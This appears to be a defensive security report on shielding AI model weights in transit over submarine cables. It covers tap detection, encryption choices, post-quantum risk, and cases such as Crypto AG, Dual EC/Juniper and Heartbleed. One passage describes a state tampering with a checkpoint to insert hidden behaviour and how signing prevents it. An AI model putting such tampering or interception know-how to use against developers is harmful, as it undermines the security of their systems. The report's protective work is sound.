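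The team inserted losses at 175 and 724 km on a 1,005 km link and disturbed an amplifier at 450 km. The receiver located all three while handling normal 400 Gb/s traffic. Its power readings differed from an OTDR's by 0.43 dB on average, and by 0.60 dB in a second test with 800 Gb/s traffic over 450 km. A tap that takes 10% of the light causes a loss about as large as the 0.43 dB error. Comparing two profiles of the same link may reveal smaller changes, because some of the errors cancel. *Linear Least Squares Estimation of Fiber-Longitudinal Optical Power Profile* (2023) cites an experiment that located a loss of 0.77 dB, or about 16% of the light.

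Sasai and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, but their threshold allows a rough estimate. They marked changes more than four standard deviations above the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, it would cross that threshold by chance about once in 16,000 readings. With about 480 readings per profile, roughly one profile in 33 would contain a false alarm, or more than 40 a day at one profile a minute. A lasting tap would keep crossing the threshold at the same spot, so the operator could avoid most false alarms by waiting for a repeat.

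Sasai, Borraccini and colleagues (2025), in *Optical Link Tomography*, reported this technique's first field trial, in which they located several losses on an installed link. *A Block Least Mean Square Method for Fiber Longitudinal Power Profile Monitoring* (2026) cites a test on a deployed 10,000 km link for submarine systems. Power monitoring can therefore work over ocean distances, but none of these experiments attempted the much harder task of finding a 1% tap over such a distance.

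### Changes in polarization

Bending or moving a fibre changes the polarization of the light inside it, meaning the direction in which the light's waves vibrate. Modern receivers already track polarization to decode the data, so an operator can monitor it without installing much new equipment.

Sadighi, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring*, tested whether software could recognise a tap from these changes. They used a 21 km unused fibre and a 63.4 km ring in a live Dublin network. They recorded each one undisturbed, under gentle bending, and with a simulated tap made with optical couplers, then trained software to classify quarter-second readings.

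When the team trained and tested the software on the same fibre, it classified 85.3% of readings correctly on the unused fibre and 97.7% on the Dublin ring. When they trained a standard classifier on one fibre and tested it on the other, it scored 11.7% in one direction and 22.5% in the reverse, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. A model designed to find what the fibres had in common raised these scores to 95.3% and 73.5%. But the team had already trained the shared part of that model on labelled examples from both fibres, so the experiment does not show that it would work on an unfamiliar cable.

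False alarms would be a serious problem for an operator. In the tests between fibres, the improved model misclassified 2.4% to 3.9% of undisturbed readings. At four readings a second, that would produce roughly 8,000 to 13,000 errors a day. In the harder direction, it also mistook 52% of gentle bends for eavesdropping, which would make routine maintenance look like an attack. An operator could reduce the errors by combining readings over several minutes, although Sadighi and colleagues did not test this.

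Polarization monitoring has worked on submarine cables for purposes other than tap detection. *Sensing with submarine optical cables* (2024) describes measurements of earthquakes and sea swell taken from the receiver of the Curie cable, which runs 10,500 km from Los Angeles to Valparaíso, while the cable carried data. *Transoceanic Phase and Polarization Fiber Sensing using Real-Time Coherent Transceiver* (2021) reports signals from distant storms and describes its prototype as sensitive enough to detect mechanical disturbances along a cable.

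These disturbances usually affect far more of the cable than a tap would. The receiver also gets the combined effect of every change to the light along the way. *Path-Integrated Polarization Rotation Signatures in Subsea Networks* (2026) finds that this makes the source of a change very hard to isolate. According to *Impact of Terminal Noise on Polarization Rotation Vector for Sensing Applications* (2026), small, brief changes stand out from the background only when the surroundings are stable.

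A fibre break is much easier to detect than a tap. *Real-Time Monitoring of Cable Break in a Live Fiber Network* (2023) found polarization changes during a real break that were well above the level normally seen over several weeks. A careful tap would probably cause a smaller change, mainly while someone was handling the fibre. Once the fibre was still again, its polarization might look normal.

### Acoustic sensing

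Distributed acoustic sensing can detect activity near a cable before anyone touches the fibre. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses and measures the light scattered back. Sound and vibration alter that light, so the cable acts like a long row of microphones.

Vidal-Moreno, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing*, tested ship detection on an existing 28 km cable in the North Sea for ten days. At a threshold of 1,000 metres, their system achieved an F1 score, which combines missed ships and false alarms, above 90%. A system that missed 10% of ships, and whose alarms were wrong 10% of the time, would score 90%. The average error in a ship's estimated distance was 141 metres.

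A ship near a cable may be doing nothing to it, so an operator in a busy sea would need other information to identify a suspicious one. The trial also did not test whether the system could detect divers or a quiet underwater vehicle.

The method's limited range is a larger problem. *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023) gives about 50 km as the limit for commercial systems at the time, and Mazur and colleagues give about 170 km for the technology in general. Even with a 170 km system at each end, the operator would cover only about 5% of a 6,500 km Atlantic cable, though that 5% includes the shallow water near the coasts, where the cable is easiest to reach.

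### Copies made inside the operator's equipment

All of these methods detect changes in the fibre or its surroundings. An operator that copies traffic inside its terminal equipment causes no such change, because the light has already left the fibre. If the operator instead splits the light inside the station, the loss may look like that of an ordinary connector. If the splitter was installed before monitoring began, its loss is part of the normal reading.

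A customer can do little to check for a tap. Sasai and colleagues note in their field trial paper that users have extremely limited access to information about equipment outside their own part of a network. Their technique could help a developer with its own transceivers at both ends of an unbroken light path, because it needs only the received signal. But if a landing station converts the light to electrical signals and retransmits them with a new laser, the developer can't measure what happened before that point.

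The operator also usually runs the monitoring system. If it is helping a government to intercept the traffic, it can simply ignore the alarm.

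## Cryptographic analysis: what encryption protects when all traffic is recorded

A developer that can't reliably detect a tap should assume that the host state has a perfect copy of everything on the link. Good encryption would make the copy unreadable if the equipment works as designed and nobody steals the keys. Both conditions have failed in practice, but the analysis first considers what encryption does when they hold.

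### How two sites set up an encrypted connection

Two machines begin by authenticating each other. Each signs part of the opening messages with its long-term private key, and the other checks the signature with the matching public key, which it already trusts. This prevents an impostor from posing as either machine, but it does not hide the traffic from an eavesdropper.

The machines must also agree on a secret key while the state records every message. Many systems use Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which both ends start from the same public numbers, *g* and *p*. One end picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by *p*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder for gᵇ. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same result:

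K = gᵃᵇ mod p

The state has *g*, *p* and both messages, but it needs *a* or *b* to calculate *K*. When *p* is 2,048 bits or longer, no known method lets an ordinary computer find either one in a useful time. Most modern links use elliptic curves, which replace the numbers with points on a curve and achieve similar security with much shorter keys.

The two ends use a one-way function to derive session keys from *K*, usually one for each direction. They use each key for one connection or a limited amount of data and then delete it, so a thief who obtains one can read only what that key encrypted.

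AES-256-GCM, a widely used combination of a cipher and a way of applying it, then encrypts the weights. The cipher, AES-256, uses a 256-bit key to scramble blocks of 16 bytes. GCM applies it to a running counter and combines the output with the data:

ciphertext block *i* = data block *i* ⊕ AES(key, nonce, *i*)

The symbol ⊕ means flipping every data bit where the matching bit of the AES output is 1. The nonce is a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. GCM also calculates a 16-byte tag from the ciphertext and the key, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag is wrong. One GCM message holds at most about 69 GB, so software has to split the trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights into at least 30 messages.

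### Searching for a 256-bit key

AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. Suppose a state had a billion machines that each tested a billion billion keys a second. On average, it would find the right key after trying half of them:

(½ × 2²⁵⁶) / 10²⁷ keys per second ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴² years

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among *N* in about √N steps. For AES-256, that means about 2¹²⁸ steps, each including an AES evaluation. At a million steps a second, far faster than the machines in current estimates could manage, the search would take about 10²⁵ years. Using *M* machines speeds up the search only by a factor of √M, so a trillion quantum computers would still need about 10¹⁹ years.

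Breaking AES-128, whose key is half as long, takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, or 585,000 years at the same speed. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) notes that NIST still approves AES-128, while several other agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for long. Either is strong enough that a state would do better to attack the key exchange or steal a key.

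### Four places to encrypt

A developer can encrypt the file itself or let equipment along the route encrypt whatever passes through. The choice decides who holds the keys.

| What does the encrypting | Who normally holds the keys | What an eavesdropper still sees |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's software, before sending the file | The developer and the destination | Sender, receiver, time and size of the transfer |
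| IPsec gateways | Whoever runs the gateways | The gateways' internet addresses, packet sizes and timing |
| MACsec network ports | Whoever runs the equipment at each end of the Ethernet link | Hardware addresses, frame numbers, frame sizes and timing |
| Optical equipment | The operator of the terminal equipment, often a carrier | That the wavelength is in use, and often little else |

Encrypting the file protects it on the cable, on relay servers and in storage until the destination uses the key to decrypt it and run the model.

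IPsec encrypts individual internet packets. To link two sites, a gateway encrypts each whole packet and wraps it in a new one, which hides the original addresses. This works over any route the carrier chooses, so it suits shared capacity. If the gateways are inline encryptors at the developer's own sites, the carriers never hold a key.

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, the units of data that local networks and many leased links carry. Network hardware can do this at full speed, but each MACsec connection runs between two ports. If one of those ports belongs to a carrier, the carrier's equipment decrypts the frames.

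Encryption in the optical equipment covers everything on a wavelength, and it hides gaps in the traffic because the equipment sends a continuous stream. But on a leased wavelength, the carrier usually holds the keys. Bryan also reports that cable operators share vendor platforms without end-to-end encryption, and that one unsigned software update to such a platform could let an attacker manipulate traffic. Optical encryption is therefore useful mainly as an addition to encryption whose keys the developer controls.

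### Why MACsec needed a longer counter

MACsec puts each frame's number into the nonce. If a number came up twice under the same key, AES would produce the same output for both frames, and a state could cancel it out by combining their ciphertexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here *C* is ciphertext and *P* is the original data. Someone who knew one frame could then read the other. Repeated nonces can also let an attacker forge GCM's tags.

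The original MACsec standard used a 32-bit counter. If a 400 Gb/s link carries frames of 1,500 bytes, ignoring the small gaps between them, the counter lasts about two minutes:

400 × 10⁹ / (1,500 × 8) ≈ 33.3 million frames a second

2³² / 33.3 million ≈ 129 seconds

The equipment has to change keys before the counter runs out, or stop sending. A 14 TB checkpoint takes 280 seconds to send at 400 Gb/s, so it would need at least two key changes during the transfer. On a 10 Gb/s link, the same counter lasts almost an hour and a half. Engineers extended the counter to 64 bits for fast links, and at 400 Gb/s the longer counter lasts about 17,500 years.

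### Forward secrecy

An older way to protect a session key is to encrypt it with the receiver's long-term public key, typically using RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Anyone who later obtains the private key can decrypt every connection they have recorded. A host state could store three years of transfers, then seize the server to get the key.

Forward secrecy prevents this. Both ends choose new random values of *a* and *b* for every connection and delete them when it closes. They use the long-term keys only for signatures. A state that seized the server could impersonate the developer from then on, but the keys to earlier transfers would no longer exist. TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, normally works this way. US agencies must support it by January 2030, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable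 encryption* (2026).

MACsec often lacks forward secrecy, because many networks use it with a fixed shared key. The equipment encrypts each new session key under the fixed key and sends it over the link, so anyone who recorded the link and later learned the fixed key could recover every session key. An encrypted file has a similar weakness for as long as its key exists. The developer can reduce this risk by sending the file through a connection with forward secrecy.

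Forward secrecy protects old traffic from stolen keys, but the recording still contains the messages gᵃ and gᵇ. If a future computer can work out *a* from gᵃ, it can be used to decrypt the recorded traffic even though *a* was deleted.

### Recording now and decrypting with a quantum computer

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a large quantum computer do this and also factor RSA keys. A state without such a machine can store encrypted traffic and wait for one.

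Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break RSA encryption have fallen quickly. Most distinguish physical qubits, the computer's hardware units, from logical qubits, groups of physical qubits that correct each other's errors. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and a co-author estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) cut this to less than a million with better arithmetic and denser storage. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowered the number again by using error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones.

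*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a quantum computer that holds atoms in beams of light. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) studies elliptic-curve cryptography, which is easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA because its keys are shorter. The most recent estimate is in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers from the quantum hardware company Alice & Bob. It assumes "cat" qubits, which are naturally resistant to one of the two main kinds of error.

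| Estimate | 2,048-bit RSA | 256-bit elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million qubits, under a week | Not estimated |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 in a month, or 139,000 in a week | Not listed |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 in 97 days | About 26,000 in ten days |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Not estimated | Under 500,000 in minutes |
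| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 in 3.14 days | About 30,000 in an hour |

These numbers are not directly comparable, because cat qubits and trapped atoms are different devices. Nobody has built any of these machines. Pappalardo and colleagues' lowest figures require cat qubits to go about 100 years without one kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If they went only an hour without that error, the RSA estimate would double to about 45,000. Cain and colleagues point out that experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms but have run error-corrected computations on only about 500.

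*Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, estimates that the largest quantum computers of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most 100 logical qubits. It also cites a much more conservative 2022 estimate that breaking an elliptic-curve key in an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. The evidence suggests that the design of the attack is improving rapidly but that hardware is still far behind.

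Public estimates may also lag behind what some states know. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and published only a mathematical proof that they exist, because they think researchers should stop releasing such details. Withholding such details may achieve little, since Żarski and colleagues report that another team openly published a method that needs comparable resources three months later.

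A state that recorded a model crossing a cable could decrypt it years later with a slow quantum computer. Babbush and colleagues distinguish quantum computers that could break a key within minutes, in time to divert a cryptocurrency payment, from slower kinds that would take days. Decrypting a 40-second delivery would require breaking only one key exchange, whereas reading everybody's traffic on a cable would require a separate run for each connection.

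### Post-quantum key exchange and the official dates

Developers can already replace the vulnerable step. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, hides a secret in a set of equations with small errors. The receiver publishes a grid of numbers, *A*, and the result of:

t = As + e (mod q)

The values in *s* and *e* are small and secret. The errors *e* prevent anyone from solving the equations for *s* by school algebra, and nobody knows another efficient method, even for a quantum computer. The sender uses *A* and *t* to encrypt a random value that only the receiver can recover, and both ends make their session keys from it. In the strongest version, the public key and the reply take 1,568 bytes each, according to Live Trading News' *KXCO Makes ML-KEM-1024 Its Default, Completing the CNSA 2.0 Algorithm Pair* (2026), a promotional article. This adds a negligible amount to a 2 TB transfer.

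The newer mathematics might still turn out to be weak. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate for standardisation, in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer. Żarski and colleagues report that the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme, withdrew it in July 2026 after a published attack. Both schemes differ in design from ML-KEM, but these cases are still good reasons to use a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange so that an attacker has to break both. NIST's guidance allows hybrids (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*), although they take more computation.

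The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires US agencies to use post-quantum key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Signatures can wait longer because a forger needs a quantum computer while a transfer is under way and can't alter one that has finished.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035, but it doesn't require agencies to replace AES. The NSA wants new purchases for national security systems to comply from January 2027. Techzine gives 2030 as the European Union's date for critical infrastructure. Coker reports milestones between 2028 and 2030 in Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan, and a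 2029 target at Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft.

These deadlines don't apply to AI developers in general, though the executive order calls for a rule that would make some federal contractors comply by the end of 2030. They are also a poor guide to when a developer should act to protect weights. If a developer sends a checkpoint in 2026 using an elliptic-curve key exchange, upgrading in 2030 won't protect a recording of that transfer.

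### How long a stolen checkpoint stays valuable

Recording a model is worthwhile only if it will still be useful when the state can decrypt it. Coker cites a warning from Microsoft and others that a code-breaking quantum computer might arrive within five years. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* describes guidance from the US budget office that current encryption could become vulnerable within a decade. A model recorded in 2026 might therefore be five or ten years old when it is decrypted.

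That is a long time in AI. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, roughly matched a large model that Meta had released less than three years earlier. By 2031, a state could probably download a free model better than today's best, so it would have little commercial reason to decrypt an old one.

Some of a checkpoint's value may last longer. A model that can help someone attack computer networks or develop a weapon doesn't lose that ability with age, and a thief can remove its safeguards. An old checkpoint may also contain private training data or reveal methods that the developer still uses. But decrypting a dangerous model adds little harm if similar models are public by then, and a lot if governments and developers have kept them restricted.

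Recording costs so little that a state may not need to settle this question. A model worth $1 billion to the state on delivery, losing half its value every six months, would be worth just under $1 million after five years. If the state sees a 10% chance of decrypting it by then, the recording is worth about $100,000, while the disks cost $40. These figures are illustrative, and the state would still have to spend time on a scarce quantum computer that it might rather use on its diplomatic adversaries' communications.

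A state might also get the key within a few weeks, by court order or by breaking into a server, while the model still has nearly all its value. For weights, this is a more serious danger than a quantum computer, so forward secrecy and protecting the keys at both ends are more urgent than ML-KEM. A developer can adopt all three, since Żarski and colleagues conclude that changing the key exchange now adds little overhead.

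### Altering a checkpoint in transit

A state that can't read a model might try to damage it or insert a hidden behaviour. Counter-mode encryption alone would not stop this, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. In one common 16-bit format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

GCM's tag prevents such changes. An attacker who alters the ciphertext without the key has to guess a new tag from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so the chance of success is negligible. The tag offers no protection against an attacker who got the key by impersonating one end during the key exchange, so the two ends must authenticate each other first.

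Link encryption detects tampering only between the two devices that hold the keys. A carrier that runs the encryption could decrypt a checkpoint, alter it and re-encrypt it with a valid tag. To guard against this, the developer can sign a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole file with a key kept at its home site. The destination checks the signature before it loads the model. The signed record should include a version number, or a state could substitute an older but genuine checkpoint. An unsigned checksum is much weaker, because an attacker who can change the file may be able to change the checksum too.

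Shared training needs the same checks on every update, because an altered update would enter the average and reach every site in the next round.

### What timing and volume reveal

Encryption barely changes the size of a transfer. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to each frame, about 2% of a 1,500-byte frame, which an eavesdropper can subtract. Someone who sees 2 TB cross the link can guess that the model has about one trillion parameters at two bytes each, or two trillion if the developer has compressed each parameter to one byte.

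An observer can learn more from repeated transfers. Bursts of equal size at regular intervals suggest that several sites are training one model, and the number of bursts shows roughly how far the run has progressed. A long gap may mean a failure. If sites send only the weights that have changed, as in Miahi and Belilovsky's system, the size of each message also shows how many changed.

The dummy data that would raise a state's storage costs can also hide much of this if the developer sends at a constant rate. On shared capacity, though, the developer would have to pay for the extra traffic. Dummy data cannot hide which two sites the link connects.

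### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties agree on a key by sending single photons (particles of light) in randomly chosen quantum states. An eavesdropper who measures a photon disturbs it. The parties compare a sample of their results and, if they find few errors, derive a key from the rest. The key's security does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so Shor's algorithm would not recover it from a recording.

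In practice, keys from quantum key distribution (QKD) would normally be used with AES. Encrypting 2 TB with a one-time pad instead would take 16 trillion bits of key, or about six months of QKD at one megabit a second.

Distance is the main obstacle to an AI developer using quantum key distribution (QKD). At the fibre loss that Sasai and colleagues measured, only about one photon in 4 × 10¹⁸ would survive 1,000 km. A source that sent a billion photons a second would deliver one every 126 years. Laboratory teams have extended the range with more elaborate methods, but a submarine cable's repeaters can't extend it, because amplifying a photon destroys its quantum state. Long QKD networks instead use relay stations, each of which learns the key. On a submarine route, these would most obviously be at landing stations, where the host state could obtain the key.

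The NSA prefers post-quantum cryptography, which it considers cheaper and easier to maintain, and does not support QKD for national security systems unless its limitations are overcome. *The debate over QKD* (Renner and Wolf, 2023) notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its French counterpart take similar views. Żarski and colleagues list the agencies' usual reasons: the ordinary channel that accompanies QKD still needs authentication, QKD works only over short distances, relays must be trusted, and real equipment is hard to evaluate. The NSA adds that anyone who disturbs the photons can stop the two ends from agreeing on a key. *Considerations on Quantum-Based Methods for Communication Security* (2018) reports the broader objection that an owner who could secure all the equipment QKD requires could probably keep out eavesdroppers without it.

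Renner and Wolf, both physicists, reply that some of the NSA's objections are unjustified and that engineers can probably resolve the problems behind the others in the foreseeable future. Terra Quantum, a company with a commercial interest in QKD, also answered the NSA in *Applicability of QKD* (2023). It accepts that current point-to-point systems are sensitive to noise, but notes that international bodies have already adopted QKD standards and argues that the two approaches complement each other.

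QKD might work over the short land fibre between Johor and Singapore. Over an ocean, the agencies' objections are much stronger than the replies, because better relays promised for the future can't protect a model sent today. A simpler option for a developer worried that ML-KEM might fail is to have staff carry a secret key to the new site with the hardware. The encryptors can then mix that key into every exchange.

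## Case reports: how encrypted links have been read

Encryption fails if the equipment is faulty or someone else gets the keys. MUSCULAR doesn't show how this happens, because the Google and Yahoo links it tapped were unencrypted. In the cases below, the owners believed their traffic was encrypted, and a state or an unknown attacker either read it or could have. As far as anyone knows, none of them involved breaking a sound modern cipher such as AES.

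A developer that expects a state to record the traffic on its link needs to know which assumption failed in each case, whether the failure made old recordings readable, and whether a second, independent encryptor would have helped. To be independent, the second encryptor would need a different manufacturer, its own keys and its own source of random numbers.

| Case | What failed | Old recordings readable? | Would a second encryptor have helped? |
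|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The manufacturer weakened its own machines | Yes | Yes |
| Juniper firewalls | An attacker could predict the random numbers | Yes, from the affected versions | Yes |
| Shared 1024-bit primes | The key exchange was too weak | Yes, for a state that had done the calculation | Only with a stronger key exchange |
| Heartbleed | Software leaked the contents of memory | Yes, without forward secrecy | Yes, on a separate machine |
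| VPN and firewall flaws, 2024–2026 | Intruders took over the device | Mostly not, with forward secrecy | Yes, if the intruders couldn't reach it |

### Machines sold with deliberate weaknesses

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the *Washington Post*, revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned it. From 1970, the CIA and the NSA controlled almost everything the company did, including the design of its algorithms, which they weakened so that they could read customers' messages. At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG's machines. The Germans left the operation in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued it until 2018.

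The evidence is unusually good. Miller used an internal CIA history from 2004 and a German one from 2008, and officials in both countries did not dispute that the histories were authentic. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), confirmed that foreign services owned the company and that it exported "weak" devices.

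According to the same report, Swiss intelligence learned this from autumn 1993 onwards and began collecting technical details and customer lists so it could break the encryption too. SecurityWeek reports that the Swiss government did not find out until late 2019. One state can therefore exploit a weakness that another planted. The CIA history suggests that as many as five or six countries may have read the messages.

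Crypto AG's customers assumed the manufacturer wanted to keep their messages secret. Because the weakness was in the machines' algorithms, an agency could record a message and decrypt it later. Encrypting the message again with an unrelated company's machine would have protected it even if the first machine failed. The Soviet Union and China suspected that Crypto AG had links to the West and never bought its machines.

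### Dual EC and the altered Juniper firewalls

Encryption equipment needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. Dual EC was a random-number generator that NIST adopted as a standard in 2006. It uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. From a secret number, *s*, it calculates *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce its next secret number. If someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, then:

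d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Whoever chooses *Q* can do so in a way that lets them know *d*, while nobody else has a practical way to find it. Someone who knows *d* can use a piece of the output to find the next secret number and predict all later output.

Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out this danger in 2007. In September 2013, Ball, Borger and colleagues reported in *Revealed* that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had created the weakness deliberately. The NSA had written the standard and eventually became its only editor. NIST withdrew its support for Dual EC after the disclosures.

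Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. The firewalls also encrypted VPN traffic between sites. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees who said the Pentagon, a major customer, had insisted on Dual EC, and that Juniper's engineers knew some experts suspected it had a back door.

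Juniper claimed two safeguards: it used its own *Q*, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) examined dozens of versions of the firewall's software and found that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running in the default setup. The 2008 release also lengthened a random value, sent unencrypted when the firewall set up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32, which made it long enough to reveal Dual EC's secret number. A laboratory that certified the software missed the error in the second generator.

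In 2012, intruders replaced Juniper's *Q* with another constant. Juniper distributed the altered software to its customers until December 2015. To confirm that this allowed decryption, Checkoway and colleagues bought a firewall and installed their own constant. They then recorded connections to three differently configured VPNs and decrypted each using only its own traffic.

Forward secrecy would not have helped, because the attacker could recalculate the secrets that the firewall had deleted. Juniper's patch could not protect traffic that had already been recorded. Recordings from 2008 to 2012 could also be readable if anyone knew the *d* for Juniper's original *Q*. Juniper has not explained how it chose that *Q*.

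The evidence of tampering is much stronger than the evidence about who did it, because researchers could examine the altered software. Bloomberg blames APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Bloomberg's sources date a second back door, a hidden master password, to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in software released in April 2013, which suggests some caution about the rest of the sources' account. China rejected the accusation. Juniper blamed a national hacking unit without naming the country, and the US government had published no finding of its own when CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* appeared.

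Nobody has identified a customer whose traffic the intruders read, but Juniper told customers they had no way to find out whether theirs had been read. Checkoway and colleagues found that the altered firewalls' random numbers looked no different from before, so no outside test would have revealed the change.

Another manufacturer's encryptor would have protected the traffic if it did not also use Dual EC. In VPNs based on the older IKEv1 protocol, a strong secret key installed at both ends would also have been enough, because the session keys depended on it too, but many companies used a guessable password instead. IKEv2 normally uses the installed key only to prove each end's identity, so even a strong one would not have helped. A developer that sends staff to a new site with a secret key must therefore check that its encryptors mix that key into the session keys.

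### One calculation for many VPNs

Many systems can use the same public prime, *p*, for Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* why this is dangerous when the prime is too small. Most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on *p*, so a state can do that work once and then break each exchange that uses *p* fairly quickly. For a 512-bit prime, the team needed a week of preparation and then about 70 seconds per exchange.

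Hardly anyone chose 512-bit primes by then, but many websites still accepted them because of American export rules from the 1990s. The team devised an attack called Logjam, in which someone on the route alters the opening messages so that both ends use a 512-bit prime. A state that only records traffic cannot do this. Among the million most popular web domains, about 8% of the sites that offered encrypted connections were vulnerable.

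Larger primes posed the greater danger to recorded traffic. In 2015, the team scanned a sample of internet addresses and found that about two-thirds of VPN servers using IPsec preferred the same 1024-bit prime, which had been in use since 1998. A state that did the preparatory calculation for that prime could have read traffic from all of those servers, provided it had recorded the key exchange and knew any secret key installed at both ends. Breaking each exchange would then have taken about 30 days on one processor core, or about an hour on 720 cores.

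Adrian and colleagues estimated that equipment to prepare for one 1024-bit prime in a year would cost about $13 million, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars they had estimated in 2015. This is slightly more than RAND's $10 million limit for an OC4 operation. But the new figure optimistically assumes that custom chips would make one stage of the calculation, which would otherwise need almost $400 million of supercomputers, 80 times cheaper, as other researchers had estimated for a related problem. Without that saving, the total would be about $400 million. The NSA could still have afforded this, since the US government's codebreaking and interception programme had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012.

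Leaked documents make it plausible that the NSA read VPN traffic by attacking a shared prime. They describe an automated system that sent recorded VPN exchanges to powerful computers, which returned the keys. The system needed both sides of the opening exchange and any secret key installed in advance, the same inputs that an attack on a shared prime would require. However, the documents also mention decrypting traffic using hacked routers, and Adrian and colleagues accept that the NSA might have used another method. Halderman and Heninger (2015), two of the paper's authors, warned that the shared-prime weakness would also put American companies at risk.

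VPN owners had assumed that a 1024-bit prime was large enough and that sharing it was harmless. Forward secrecy would not have protected them. A second encryptor would have kept the traffic secret if it used a 2,048-bit prime or an elliptic curve, but with the same prime it would have added only 30 core-days to the state's work.

### Heartbleed and flaws in boundary devices

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from March 2012 until its disclosure in April 2014. It let an outsider read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, usually without leaving a record. The survey firm Netcraft estimated that it affected about 17% of web servers with trusted certificates. Cloudflare initially doubted that an attacker could use it to get a server's private key, so it set up a test server and invited people to try, and the first person succeeded within a day.

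A state that stole a server's private key through Heartbleed could have decrypted its old recordings of connections that lacked forward secrecy, which many websites did not yet use in 2014. For connections with forward secrecy, it could have impersonated the server or looked for session keys still in memory. The encryption was sound, but its users had assumed that the software would keep its memory private. If a developer had encrypted a model on a separate machine before sending it, Heartbleed would not have exposed the weights on the link.

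More recent attacks have given intruders control of whole VPN devices and firewalls. In June 2024, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre said that a Chinese state campaign had broken into at least 20,000 FortiGate devices in 2022 and 2023. The attackers infected 14,000 of them before the manufacturer, Fortinet, announced the flaw, so even owners who installed every patch immediately could have been victims.

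In January 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect VPN devices made by Ivanti because attackers were exploiting flaws in them. Pulse Secure formerly owned the product line. According to Bloomberg, hackers suspected to be APT 5 had attacked Pulse Secure devices at dozens of companies and government agencies in 2021. In September 2025, CISA issued another emergency order for Cisco firewalls, some of which attackers had altered to keep their access after restarts and software upgrades. A further order in February 2026 covered Cisco equipment that manages the connections between an organisation's sites.

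These figures count devices that attackers entered, not traffic they decrypted. Many of the devices connected employees to their office network and would never have carried a model. An inline encryptor on a private link is also harder to reach than a VPN device that must accept connections from the internet. An intruder may still reach it through the network its administrators use.

The owners assumed that a device meant to keep intruders out was itself secure. An intruder who controls such a device can read everything it decrypts from then on. Forward secrecy keeps most earlier recordings unreadable. A second encryptor further inside the site protects the later traffic too, as long as the intruder cannot reach it from the first device. So does encrypting the file before it leaves the storage system.

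### How the NSA combined these methods

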